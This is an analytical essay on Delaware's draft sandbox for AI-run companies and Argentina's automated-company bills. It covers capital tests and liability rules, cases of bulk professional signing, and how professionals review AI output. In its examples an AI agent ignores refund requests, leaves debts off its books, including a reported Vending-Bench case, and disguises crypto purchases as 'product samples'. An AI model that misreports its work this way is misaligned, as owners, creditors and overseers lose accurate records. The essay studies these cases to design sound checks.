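A committee with ten voting members would admit companies to the sandbox. The voting members would be the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice of the state supreme court, the chair of the state's AI commission, two Delaware lawyers, two people with experience in AI, and two people of any background chosen by the secretary of state. The draft reserves no seat for an accountant, although the committee would have to judge whether applicants have enough capital.

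The two lawyers on the committee would vote on applications, normally within 30 days, and help oversee the programme, but they would not vouch for any company. The governor could replace them at any time. The chief justice's seat might cause a conflict later, because Delaware's Court of Chancery would hear all disputes over transactions in the sandbox, and appeals from that court go to the supreme court.

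Applicants can ask for exemptions from Delaware laws, regulations and licensing requirements. The committee can grant an exemption only if the agency that enforces the rule agrees, and criminal and consumer protection laws always apply. Two people who worked on the proposal told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee what companies would ask for.

An AIC that prepares accounts for other businesses could, for example, ask to issue review reports without an accountant's licence. The state board of accountancy would presumably have to approve this, and would have good reasons to refuse. If it agreed, software could sign a report that now needs a licensed human's signature. An exemption would not change federal law, so listed companies would still need an independent auditor and AICs would still need a lawyer in federal court.

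The draft is stricter about registered agents. An AIC's registered agent must serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs, have a staffed office in Delaware and follow the state's rules on verifying identities. The Court of Chancery can bar an agent that breaks the rules. The requirement to have other clients addresses the problem of specialists who depend on AI-run companies for nearly all their income, although the drafters may have borrowed the number from existing Delaware law, which sets extra requirements for registered agents with more than 50 clients.

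The threshold of 50 is low. Suppose a firm charges each client $100 a year and serves 51 ordinary companies and 5,000 AICs. It qualifies, but it earns $5,100 from the ordinary companies and $500,000 from the AICs. It would also rarely learn anything about an AIC's conduct, because its main task is to pass on mail.

Outsiders would find it hard to check any of this work, although Governor Matt Meyer promised when Delaware announced the sandbox initiative that it would prioritise "transparency, public trust, and thoughtful oversight" (Delaware News, 2025). Under the draft, the records that companies submit are not public, and the state may share them only with other authorities. Nobody can appeal the committee's decision to admit or reject a company. A bank considering a loan to an AIC would have to ask the AIC for the proof of capital, because it could not get it from the state. In Coffee's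 terms, secrecy lowers p, the chance that wrongdoing is discovered and someone is blamed for it.

### The capital test

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized" at all times. This has five parts. It must be able to continue as a going concern, have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts when they fall due. It must have cash or safe short-term securities at least equal to a minimum amount that the secretary of state sets. And its balance sheet must satisfy

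total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital

Liabilities include contingent ones, which are debts that depend on a future event, such as losing a lawsuit.

Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and the AIC has assets of $1 million, mostly heaters in a warehouse, and recorded liabilities of $870,000. Fifty shops have each returned 20 faulty heaters, bought for $50 apiece. The AIC owes the shops a total of $50,000 in refunds, and the returned heaters are worthless. The agent has ignored the shops' emails, as Opus 5 did with some refund requests in Vending-Bench, and has not recorded the debt.

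| | According to the agent's books | With the refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total liabilities, including contingent ones | $870,000 | $920,000 |
| Minimum capital | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Margin | $30,000 | −$20,000 |

The AIC appears to pass by $30,000 but fails by $20,000. Paying the refunds would not help, because assets and liabilities would both fall by $50,000. The member would have to put in slightly more than $20,000 for the AIC to pass.

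A company can pass the balance-sheet test and still fail the cash requirement. Money that the AIC has pledged as collateral does not count as cash. If the AIC has $120,000 in the bank but has pledged $40,000 of it for a loan, it has only $80,000 in usable cash and fails the requirement, regardless of how much its heaters are worth.

Contingent debts are harder to count. Suppose that, apart from the refunds, a shop is suing the AIC for $200,000 and has a 10 percent chance of winning. If the AIC counts the expected loss of $20,000, it still passes by $10,000. If it counts the full claim, it fails by $170,000. The draft does not specify which figure to use. American accounting rules generally require a company to record such a loss only when it is probable, so the AIC's ordinary accounts might leave it out. Until somebody settles which figure counts, an accountant could not certify that an AIC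 is adequately capitalised, because two competent accountants could reach opposite answers from the same facts.

The going-concern requirement is also awkward for a company that must finish its test within 24 months. Accountants usually look at least a year ahead, so an AIC in its last year might fail the requirement only because its time in the sandbox is running out.

### What a member loses when the test fails

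Section 81-303 starts with the usual rule that owners do not owe their company's debts. If an AIC is adequately capitalised, an injured person also cannot make the member pay merely by arguing that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. If the AIC was short of capital at the time of the harmful act, the injured person can try these arguments, but the shortage does not automatically make the member liable.

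The additional protection therefore depends on the date of the act. The member keeps it if the AIC sold a dangerous heater in May, before the shops returned the faulty ones, but loses it if the AIC sold the heater in June, when it already owed the refunds. A court might have to reconstruct the AIC's balance sheet for a single day from records the agent wrote.

Creditors have a simpler claim. The member must add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and a creditor can enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. In the example, that claim is worth slightly more than $20,000.

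Both claims could turn out to be uncollectable, because the member in the sandbox is always a company or another entity, and it may own nothing except the AIC. A burned shop could win against a member LLC that has no money, while the LLC's limited liability protects its human owner. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised themselves, but the draft defines the term only for AICs and does not clearly require the member to keep its own money afterwards. The state could solve this by requiring a deposit or a guarantee from the human owner.

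### Who would notice the missing $50,000

Section 81-103 would presume that the agent knows about the refunds, since the emails are in its inbox. That may help someone who sues later, but it does not make the agent tell anyone.

The additional protection depends on how much capital the AIC really has, so a member can lose that protection even if he honestly believed the books. This gives owners a stronger incentive to check the books than a representation letter does. The member may also see any of the AIC's records, but to find the refunds he would have to read the shops' emails or call some of the shops, because the agent's balance sheet looks fine.

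The rules on payments to the member are weaker. The agent may decide to pay out profits as long as the AIC remains adequately capitalised, and it may rely on accounts that use reasonable accounting methods. If it relies on its own books and pays the member $29,000, the real capital shortage grows from $20,000 to $49,000. The member is personally liable to return an improper payment only if he knew it broke the rules, though he would still have to make up the missing capital.

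Each shop knows about its own $1,000 but not about the other 49. Before doing business with a shop, the AIC must explain how to complain to the state, and such complaints may be the most likely way for the problem to be discovered. If ten shops complain about refunds in the same month, an official could notice the pattern.

The sandbox administrator (the secretary of state or an appointee) can ask for the AIC's records at any time. The draft uses the phrase "for audit", but "audit" here means an official inspection. The administrator might never carry one out, and an official who read only the balance sheet would find nothing wrong.

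An accountant could find the refunds without doing a full audit. The AIC might pay for agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant confirms the cash with the bank and asks a sample of shops whether the AIC owes them anything. If the AIC has 500 customers and owes refunds to 50 of them, the chance that a random sample of 30 includes at least one of those shops is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 percent

If only half of the shops reply, the chance is still about 79 percent. The accountant should pick the shops from the delivery company's records, because the agent could leave unhappy customers off its own list.

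The state could require such a check without a new bill. The committee can add admission requirements and attach conditions to each approval, so it could demand an accountant's report every six months. The June draft lets the committee decide whether to do so.

### The case for the AIC and the A-corp

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail, and that without a legal home in the United States these companies would move offshore, where no court could reach them. An AIC would give injured people a defendant with a name, an address and some capital. Its customers would know that the test is temporary and that the state does not endorse it, and officials could shut it down. The draft also excludes banking.

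This argument has some force, because the online store can already operate as a Delaware LLC without minimum capital, a record of the agent's actions or anyone's permission. An AIC would be safer for its customers. But since the LLC remains available, owners who want to avoid scrutiny have no reason to form an AIC. The sandbox would mostly attract owners who want legal certainty about their agent's authority or an exemption from some rule, while M-corps could stay outside it. Good results from the sandbox would therefore be weak evidence of how AI-run companies behave elsewhere.

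Both authors also have an interest in the proposal. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework with industry. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, who would chair the committee and set the minimum capital. According to Spotlight Delaware, she told the state's AI commission that a new type of entity would be a "huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, so even 10,000 of them would bring in only $10 million, or about half a percent of the more than $2 billion that Delaware already collects from companies. The state would therefore have little temptation at first to attract AICs by setting a low minimum, but the temptation would grow if they became popular.

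The A-corp that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose in *How to Count AIs* addresses a different problem. After an accident, it may be hard to tell which AI caused the harm, because software can copy itself, split into many instances or combine several models. Under the proposal, the company would own property, sign contracts and be sued, instead of any particular model. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect the AI managers to guard the company's digital certificate carefully, because any agent that obtains it can spend the company's money.

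Delaware's draft has nothing equivalent. A supplier who receives an order from an AIC sees a registration number, which an impostor could copy. The A-corp would also require identifiable human owners, whereas an AIC's certificate of formation names only the member, which in the sandbox is another entity. The A-corp is better designed on both points, but its certificate would not show whether the agent had falsified its books, so an accountant would still have to contact the shops. If an agent did harm without using the certificate, the victim might have no claim against the A-corp and would have to find whoever was running the agent.

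### The critics and the congressional inquiry

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports the most prominent challenge so far. On 26 October 2026 Representative James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Meyer for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He was concerned that the AIC could protect owners and investors from liability for harm, and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the liability shield seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough.

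The shield has wider exceptions than Baker suggests. A member is liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law", and the draft counts a violation as wilful even if the person didn't know the law prohibited the conduct but should have. An owner who read about the heater fires and kept selling could well be liable. An owner who never saw the complaints has a better defence, which gives owners a reason to leave complaints to the agent. Baker's criticism is most convincing for the owners behind the member LLC, who risk little beyond what they put into it.

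Comer will soon lose his position because Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The committee's incoming chairman is Robert Garcia, according to *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026). Garcia's letters to those 13 allies suggest that he has other priorities, but he could continue the inquiry. In late October, Meyer's office was still reviewing Comer's letter.

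### The Argentine government's bill

Argentina's government included automated companies in a general reform of company law. The minister of deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, and the head of the company registry presented the bill to senators, according to the Senado de la Nación's *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*.

Accounts of the original bill conflict. Stanciuc describes a required human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the original text did not require a responsible human. They may be describing different drafts, or different types of company, since iProfesional discusses automated companies together with DAOs. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the company registry, thought the media had made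 more of the bill than its text justified, according to Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026).

If Stanciuc's description is right, unlimited liability would put everything the promoter owns at risk. This is a serious threat to a wealthy founder but a much smaller one to a stand-in who has only $5,000 in savings to lose.

Sturzenegger told senators in June that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics doubted this. The lawyer Fernando Tomeo warned that innovation should not be an excuse to weaken principles that had worked for decades (Tomeo (2026), in *Milei vs. Harari*). For Grispo, the key question was who would answer for it if an AI's decision caused harm (Grispo (2026), in *¿Quién responde si una empresa manejada por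 IA causa un daño?*).

The government gave way on 19 August 2026, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them. iProfesional quotes her as referring both to responsible natural persons and to a management body with at least one legal person competent to control automated systems. Under the second description, the responsible party could be another company, which no court can imprison and which could fill the role for a thousand automated companies at once. However, it is promising that she would require competence. Under Delaware's draft, the applicant must show an adequate understanding of its test, but the human contact or representative needs no particular skill.

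iProfesional's account mentions no role for accountants, but current Argentine law already gives them one in larger companies. Listed companies and large stock companies must appoint a *síndico*, or statutory auditor, who has to be a lawyer or an accountant and must examine the books at least every three months. Smaller companies can usually do without one. If the reform keeps this office, a large automated company organised in this way would have a licensed professional checking it throughout the year. The shareholders choose the *síndico*, though, so the owner of an AI-run company could look for one who asks few questions.

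When Bullrich spoke, senators had not agreed on the final wording. The committee planned to hear more witnesses the following week, and the full Senate could not vote before the second week of September.

### The rival SIMOSO bill

The bill competing with the Senate's is the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (SIMOSO), in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house. It is based on the principle that every company needs at least one responsible human living in Argentina. Both houses would have to pass it for it to become law.

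| Subject | Delaware's draft | SIMOSO bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the company | One member, which is itself an entity during the test | A human who lives in Argentina |
| Licence for that person | Not required | Not required |
| Money for victims | Minimum capital | Insurance, for larger or riskier companies |
| Records | A signed record of every action | Records that let authorities reconstruct relevant automated decisions |
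| Outside examination | Officials may ask for records | The registry may audit up to 5 percent of companies in the simplified regime each year |
| Public information | The state keeps submitted records confidential | A free public file names the officers and real owners and lists sanctions |

SIMOSO defines an automated company as one that runs its ordinary operations wholly or partly on algorithms or AI and needs no human employees for daily tasks. Andon Market might not meet this definition because it relies on human attendants.

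Under article 21, the responsible human answers for the system's lawful operation and for the company's duties to workers, customers and the tax office. If the post stays empty for more than 30 days, the managers and any owners who tolerated this become personally liable for debts that arise during the vacancy. This gives owners a strong reason to fill the post, but not necessarily with somebody capable. The article does not require the person to have qualifications, access to the agent's logs or the power to switch it off. Nor does it limit how many companies one person can serve, so a stand-in could take the job as easily as the directors of Sark took theirs.

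Article 20 may even make this job safer. It creates a voluntary register of important AI systems. If a company registers its systems and keeps the entries up to date, the law presumes that its responsible human has been diligent unless someone proves otherwise. A stand-in who had never examined the system could therefore get legal protection from a form that the agent itself filled in.

Article 22 would require automated companies above a certain size or level of risk to buy insurance for harm to others. Regulations would set the threshold, and small businesses would be exempt. To avoid paying for burned shops, an insurer could refuse to cover an agent that sells dangerous heaters, or ask an accountant to check the refund records first. Article 23 would help by requiring the company to keep records from which an authority or a court can reconstruct the agent's relevant decisions. The article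 gives insurers no right to see these records, so they would have to ask for access in the policy.

Article 15 lets the registry choose up to 5 percent of the companies in the simplified regime each year for a full compliance audit. The company neither picks nor pays the auditor, which avoids the main weakness that Coffee identified in ordinary audits. However, the registry may choose fewer than 5 percent, and the article does not require the auditors to be accountants. These audits would not cover automated companies outside the simplified regime.

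If the registry audited the full 5 percent of companies each year, chosen at random, a company would have about a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95^5) of at least one audit in five years. Suppose an owner gains $50,000 in a year by not paying refunds, and an audit would always discover this. With a 5 percent chance of an audit that year, the expected penalty would exceed the gain only if the penalty were more than $1 million.

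The registry could improve these odds, because the article lets it prioritise riskier sectors within the 5 percent. If the simplified regime had 100,000 companies, 1,000 of them automated, the registry could audit 5,000 companies a year. If it treated the automated companies as a high-risk sector, it could audit all of them every year.

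## Signatures given in bulk: audits, foreclosures, debt suits and tax returns

A registry that audits one company in twenty each year leaves most of the checking to the people who sign the other companies' papers. Three American cases, involving an audit firm, a group of mortgage companies and a law firm that sued debtors, show how little some signers check when they have hundreds or thousands of documents to sign. None of the cases involved an AI-run company, but an AI agent could easily produce similar papers in even larger numbers.

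### BF Borgers

BF Borgers, based in a suburb of Denver, had the eighth-largest client list of any American audit firm but only 50 staff, ten of them certified public accountants, Foley reported for the Financial Times. Its public-company clients rose from 80 in 2019 to 168 in 2021, according to the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022). One partner was responsible for 147 of their audits in a year. If that partner had worked 2,000 hours a year on nothing else, each client would have had less than 14 hours, including reviews of its quarterly accounts.

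A second accountant is supposed to review every such audit before the firm issues its report. At BF Borgers, two people did about 96 percent of these reviews, and the inspectors doubted that either knew enough to do them. Both recorded their reviews through a single login that the partners in charge could also use, so the reviewer's initials in a file did not show that anybody had reviewed the audit.

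The SEC (2024) later found that staff at BF Borgers had copied the previous year's working papers and changed only the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* describes how one employee used different usernames to sign off as the staff auditor, the partner and the reviewer within seconds. At least 75 percent of the filings that relied on the firm's work for 369 clients between January 2021 and June 2023 contained audits or reviews that broke the PCAOB's standards.

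The firm had an auditor's right to see its clients' records, so better access would not have helped. It earned a fee from each new client and spent almost nothing copying old papers.

Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in eight of the nine audits they examined in 2019 and in all ten in 2021, but the client list kept growing. Their criticism of the partner's workload was secret at first, because the law lets the PCAOB publish such criticism only if a firm has not dealt with it within 12 months. The published findings might also have seemed harmless to clients, because none of the ten deficient audits fell into the PCAOB's category for incorrect opinions. An auditor who checks nothing still gives a correct opinion if the company's accounts are correct.

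In May 2024 the firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Both accepted a permanent ban from auditing public companies. The penalties came to about $38,000 per client. In a similar case in 2009, the audit firm Moore & Associates gave up $179,500 and its owner paid $130,000, according to PLI's *Auditor Fraud and the Related Client Impact*. Moore & Associates had more than 300 clients, so the total was about $1,000 per client.

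Auditors at firms that don't fake their audits can also have heavy workloads. Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* reports that at Marcum, a much larger firm, one partner had 75 public clients and one reviewer had 118.

### Foreclosure affidavits

In about half of American states, a lender has to go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. Lenders usually prove their case with an affidavit, in which an employee swears to know from the records how much the borrower owes and who owns the mortgage.

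The leader of a document team at GMAC Mortgage, later part of Ally Financial, testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month without looking at the records behind them, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Signing 10,000 in a 160-hour month would leave about 58 seconds for each.

However, 10,000 a month is the highest estimate. The New Jersey Administrative Office of the Courts' *In the Matter of Residential Mortgage Foreclosure Pleading and Document Irregularities* (2010) attributes about 10,000 documents a month to his whole team of thirteen and adds that he later gave a figure of 6,000 to 8,000. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* treats the later testimony as his personal total, possibly as high as 10,000. Even at 6,000 a month, he would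 have had 96 seconds per document, far too little to check a loan's history.

Other signers worked faster. A Wells Fargo employee testified that she signed 300 to 500 documents in about two hours a day, or one every 14 to 24 seconds. A manager at Chase said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

Most signers were not licensed professionals. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) found that some signers at Wells Fargo had little or no education beyond high school. Wells Fargo and Chase gave employees titles such as "vice president" only so that they could sign. They earned a salary, not a fee for each document, and their employers wanted the papers quickly. Most of the Wells Fargo signers checked only that their name was typed correctly.

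The case still matters for accountants and lawyers. These employees did not read what they signed, even though signing a false affidavit can be perjury, a threat at least as serious as losing a licence. Licensed lawyers then filed the affidavits in court. In one New Jersey case, a law firm's lawyers attached signature pages that an employee of an outside company had signed in bulk. The lawyers filed at least 251 documents in her name after she had left the company.

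Lawyers for borrowers who contested their foreclosures exposed the practice by questioning the signers under oath. Such challenges were unusual, because in New Jersey 94 percent of foreclosure cases went uncontested in 2010. In 2012 five mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, according to the Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*. More than $20 billion of this was relief for borrowers, such as reduced debts. The settlement also covered other abuses, so its size doesn't measure the cost of the signatures alone.

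New York tried to solve the problem by adding a lawyer's signature. From October 2010, the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* required the lender's lawyer in every residential foreclosure to file a personal affirmation that the papers were accurate. The court system's *2014 Report of the Chief Administrator* shows what happened to new cases.

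| Year | Foreclosure cases filed in New York |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 47,664 |
| 2010 | 46,572 |
| 2011 | 16,655 |
| 2012 | 25,411 |
| 2013 | 46,696 |

Foreclosure filings fell by 64 percent in a year. The courts attributed this largely to the new rule, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Courts see foreclosure filings rise even with new stringent requirements* (2014). Several large banks had also suspended foreclosures on their own in late 2010, which probably explains part of the fall. Some lenders started cases but failed to take the next step, which required the affirmation. NYRL (2014), a coalition of consumer and housing groups, quotes the state's chief administrative judge as saying the best explanation was that these lenders could not comply.

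This is the best evidence in the three cases that a professional's signature can stop something. Lawyers who had been filing affidavits without reading them apparently hesitated once they had to vouch for the facts themselves. But filings were back at their old level by 2013, and the number of cases doesn't show whether lenders had put their records in order, as the rule intended, or lawyers had become used to signing.

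### The Hanna firm

In 2014, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm that sued people over unpaid credit-card debts. The complaint, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C.* (2014), alleges that the firm filed more than 350,000 suits in Georgia in five years, with 8 to 16 lawyers at any time. One lawyer signed about 138,000 of them in 2009 and 2010, or about 1,300 a week.

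According to the complaint, an automated system and support staff decided whom to sue and for how much. The lawyers checked the finished documents for grammar and spelling, and the firm expected them to spend no more than a minute on each. Many of the debts belonged to companies that had bought them cheaply and often could not produce the original contract, so even a careful lawyer might have had little to read.

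Most of the people sued either settled or lost automatically because they did not respond. When someone did respond, the firm often dropped the case. It dropped more than 40,000 cases after serving the papers, and people who hired a lawyer were almost four times as likely to have their case dismissed. The CFPB believes the firm often dropped cases because it could not prove its claims.

In July 2015, a judge ruled that lawyers must meaningfully review the facts before they file. The firm settled that December. It paid $3.1 million and could no longer sue unless a lawyer had reviewed specific documents about the debt and kept a record of the review, the CFPB announced. The firm denied the allegations and said it settled to end the expense of the lawsuit, according to American Banker's *Hanna & Associates Agrees to End Collection Lawsuit Mill Case*.

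The $3.1 million penalty came to less than $9 per lawsuit. If a lawyer's time cost the firm $90 an hour, ten minutes of checking per suit would have cost $15, or $5.25 million in total. Skipping the checks would have been cheaper even if the firm had known it would have to pay the penalty. The restrictions on future suits probably hurt the firm more than the penalty did.

### Why nobody checked

Coffee's inequality explains when a professional refuses to go along with a client's wrongdoing. A similar one explains when a professional bothers to look. A signer who cares only about money skips the check when

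c > q × r × D

where c is the cost of checking one document, q is the chance that it contains an error the check would catch, r is the chance that somebody later finds the error and blames the signer, and D is what the signer then loses.

In all three cases, c was high relative to the price of a signature and r was very low. A minute or two allows only a glance, and anything more would have required many more staff. Standard forms made the documents look alike, so a false one did not stand out. Few people read them critically. Borrowers and debtors mostly stayed away from court, and investors could not see BF Borgers' working papers. Enforcement came years later, if at all. Delve's anonymous accusers describe much the same conditions in SOC 2 reports.

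D does not grow in step with the volume either. The BF Borgers partner risked the same licence on 147 audits as on one.

AI agents could strengthen most of these conditions. An agent can produce a thousand sets of accounts in the same neat format, and an accountant who gets them all through one platform will be under pressure to charge very little for each. But agents could also reduce c, because software can compare every entry in a company's books with its bank statement for a few cents. A signer with 1,000 clients could then do at least this check for each of them. Lenders and tax offices could run the same comparison, which would raise r.

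### The tax preparer's signature

Suppose the online store is a single-owner LLC, and the owner pays an accountant $900 to prepare his tax return. The agent sends the accountant a one-page summary listing $1.2 million in expenses, including $40,000 for "product samples". The agent actually spent that $40,000 on crypto tokens.

Under Section 6694 of the Internal Revenue Code, the accountant can owe a penalty if the return understates the tax because of an unreasonable position. The penalty is the greater of $1,000 or half of what the accountant earned from the return. For wilful or reckless conduct, it rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75 percent of those earnings. On this return, the penalty would be $1,000 unless the conduct was wilful or reckless.

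But preparers may generally rely in good faith on what the client tells them, without verifying it. They have to ask questions only if the information looks incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete, or if the law requires particular facts or records for a deduction. Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for people who represent taxpayers before the IRS, has a similar standard. Spending $40,000 on samples is not obviously wrong for a shop with $1.2 million in expenses. If the accountant accepts the summary and the IRS later finds the tokens, he has probably done nothing punishable.

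The rule works only if false information tends to look false. It often does in a disorganised owner's shoebox of receipts, but not in the consistent records an agent can produce. To find the tokens, the accountant would have to check the bank statement to see who received the money. A good accountant might do this anyway, but many would not for $900.

Preparers have little financial reason to check more thoroughly. Suppose a proper check costs $150, the return has a 5 percent chance of containing an error that the check would find, and the IRS has a 1 percent chance of discovering that error and penalising the preparer. If the penalty is $1,000, checking saves the preparer an average of 50 cents. The client might also sue over bad work, but an owner who never looks at the books is unlikely to do so.

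Circular 230 lets the Treasury suspend or disbar lawyers, accountants and enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the federal government). It mostly does not cover other paid preparers. In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the IRS had no power to license people who only prepare returns. An owner who dislikes an accountant's questions can go to one of these other preparers, or have the AI agent fill in the return with tax software, in which case no preparer signs it.

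Sales are harder to hide than expenses, because card processors tell the IRS what they pay each business, and the agency's computers can compare that total with the return. The IRS gets no such report for an expense like product samples. A preparer's signature therefore adds most where the IRS has no outside figure, but the rules let the preparer rely on the client there.

### Compilations and annual filings

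A compilation requires even less of the accountant. Under the AICPA's standards, he has to understand the client's accounting policies, read the accounts and consider whether they contain obvious material errors, but he does not have to question anyone or test any figures. If he learns that the records are incomplete or wrong, he must ask for corrections and withdraw if he does not get them.

If the store's agent had left $50,000 in refunds out of the books, as in the Delaware example, the accountant could read the balance sheet in ten minutes, find no obvious error, and issue a compilation report that complies with the standards.

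Strictly speaking, that would not be a rubber stamp, because the report states that the accountant provides no assurance. But a small lender or supplier may see an accountant's letterhead and assume that somebody checked the accounts. When a human keeps the books, the accountant improves the accounts by catching wrong categories and sums. An agent makes fewer of these mistakes, so the same service adds less, but readers trust the letterhead as much as before.

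Accountants can also prepare accounts without issuing a report, if each page carries a notice that the accountant provides no assurance. Firms that do only this work generally stay outside the AICPA's peer review programme.

Annual filings with the state are already a formality in most places. A Delaware LLC pays a flat yearly tax and files no annual report. A Delaware corporation files a report that names its directors and an officer signs it, but no licensed professional takes part and no official checks whether the directors do anything.

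After these filings, compilations are the most likely to become formalities, followed by the expense side of tax returns and, close behind, lawsuits that nobody defends. An agent that manages a subscription business could find 5,000 customers who stopped paying and draft a complaint against each in an afternoon. Rule 11 and its state equivalents would require a lawyer to inquire into each claim, as they required the Hanna firm to do. Contested lawsuits are safer because the opponent's lawyer is paid to find mistakes. An audit for a bank is somewhere in between, depending on whether the bank questions the auditor.

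### How well professionals check AI's work

Some professionals will use AI for the checking as well. In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and studied records from 79 small and mid-sized companies. Accountants who used AI supported about 55 percent more clients a week, kept more detailed ledgers and closed the monthly books about a week sooner. It is encouraging that the quality measures improved along with the volume, although better-organised firms may simply have adopted AI sooner. Neither quality measure shows whether the accountants would notice a false entry.

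*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a test of reviewing. The researchers randomly assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks with or without AI. Students who used a reasoning model from OpenAI worked faster and wrote better analyses, but they also handed in more invented material. The model is long out of date, and students without real clients may check less than lawyers do.

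Qazi and colleagues (2025) isolated the problem better in an experiment with 44 doctors, all trained in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six cases with an AI model's advice. For half of the doctors, the advice in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others. The doctors knew that AI makes mistakes and were free to ignore its advice. Accountants and lawyers may behave differently, but there is no obvious reason they would do better.

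Court filings offer evidence from real work. AI models sometimes invent cases, and a lawyer can catch this by looking up each citation. Researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about invented material had passed 1,000 entries by spring 2026, though many involved people without a lawyer.

Judges have punished some lawyers who did no more than sign a filing. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a motion did not exist. A federal judge in Wyoming fined the lawyer who had used AI $3,000, and fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on the motion and they had not read it. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not working, so she removed three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. One was the head of the practice group, whose name was on motions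 that he had not checked.

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge in New York for a filing with invented citations and other errors, which the opposing lawyers had found. The firm had more safeguards than most. It had rules for checking AI's work, but the people who prepared the filing did not follow them, and a second review missed the errors.

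Accounting firms have had similar trouble outside audits. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher had noticed the errors.

False citations are about the easiest AI errors to catch, since anyone with access to a legal database can check one in a minute and an opponent has a strong reason to do so. If lawyers at leading firms still miss them, accountants will probably miss more of the errors that only a bank or supplier could reveal. However, the known cases can't show how many invented citations lawyers catch before filing, and that number may be very large.

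Better models may not solve this. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images of cluttered baggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. An accountant who has approved 500 correct sets of accounts from the same agent may likewise read the next set less carefully. Firms could counter this by planting known errors in the files, as airport security services do by adding images of weapons to baggage scans.

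### The engineer's seal

Engineers have a stricter rule. American states require a licensed engineer's seal on the plans for most large buildings and bridges, and engineers may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", which generally means their direct control and personal supervision. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers, an engineer who only reviews documents after others have finished them does not meet this standard.

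The rule therefore prohibits what the signers at GMAC and the Hanna firm did, and even a careful reading of a finished document does not satisfy it. The society's ethics board has applied the rule to an engineer who sealed AI-generated plans after a cursory review, and found that the engineer had not been in responsible charge.

State boards can test compliance by questioning the engineer. Under Florida's rules, the board considers whether the engineer can explain the engineering decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt of his or her competence. A person who sealed plans for a fee without having worked on them would struggle to do this. An engineer who takes over another's unfinished project may seal it, but in Florida he or she must redo the work, including the calculations.

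Boards can reprimand, fine or suspend engineers, or revoke their licences. The best-known case followed the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, which killed 114 people. A change to the steel rods holding up the walkways had doubled the load on a connection, and nobody at the engineering firm had calculated whether the connection would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of his superior, who had sealed the drawings. In 1988 a state appeals court upheld both revocations and rejected the superior's argument that he was not responsible for work he had delegated.

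Boards mostly act on complaints, so engineers who sell their seals can go unnoticed for years. But engineering work gets outside checks that bookkeeping does not. A city official usually examines the plans before construction, contractors notice parts that do not fit, and a bad design may fail visibly.

The rule would be easiest to apply to lawyers' court filings. A lawyer could sign only if she had chosen the claims, decided what evidence they needed and directed the research, whether a person or an AI carried it out. Judges already question lawyers about invented citations, and they could ask the kind of questions Florida asks engineers. The lawyer who signed 1,300 suits a week could not have explained any of them. The Hanna settlement moved toward this rule by requiring a record of each review.

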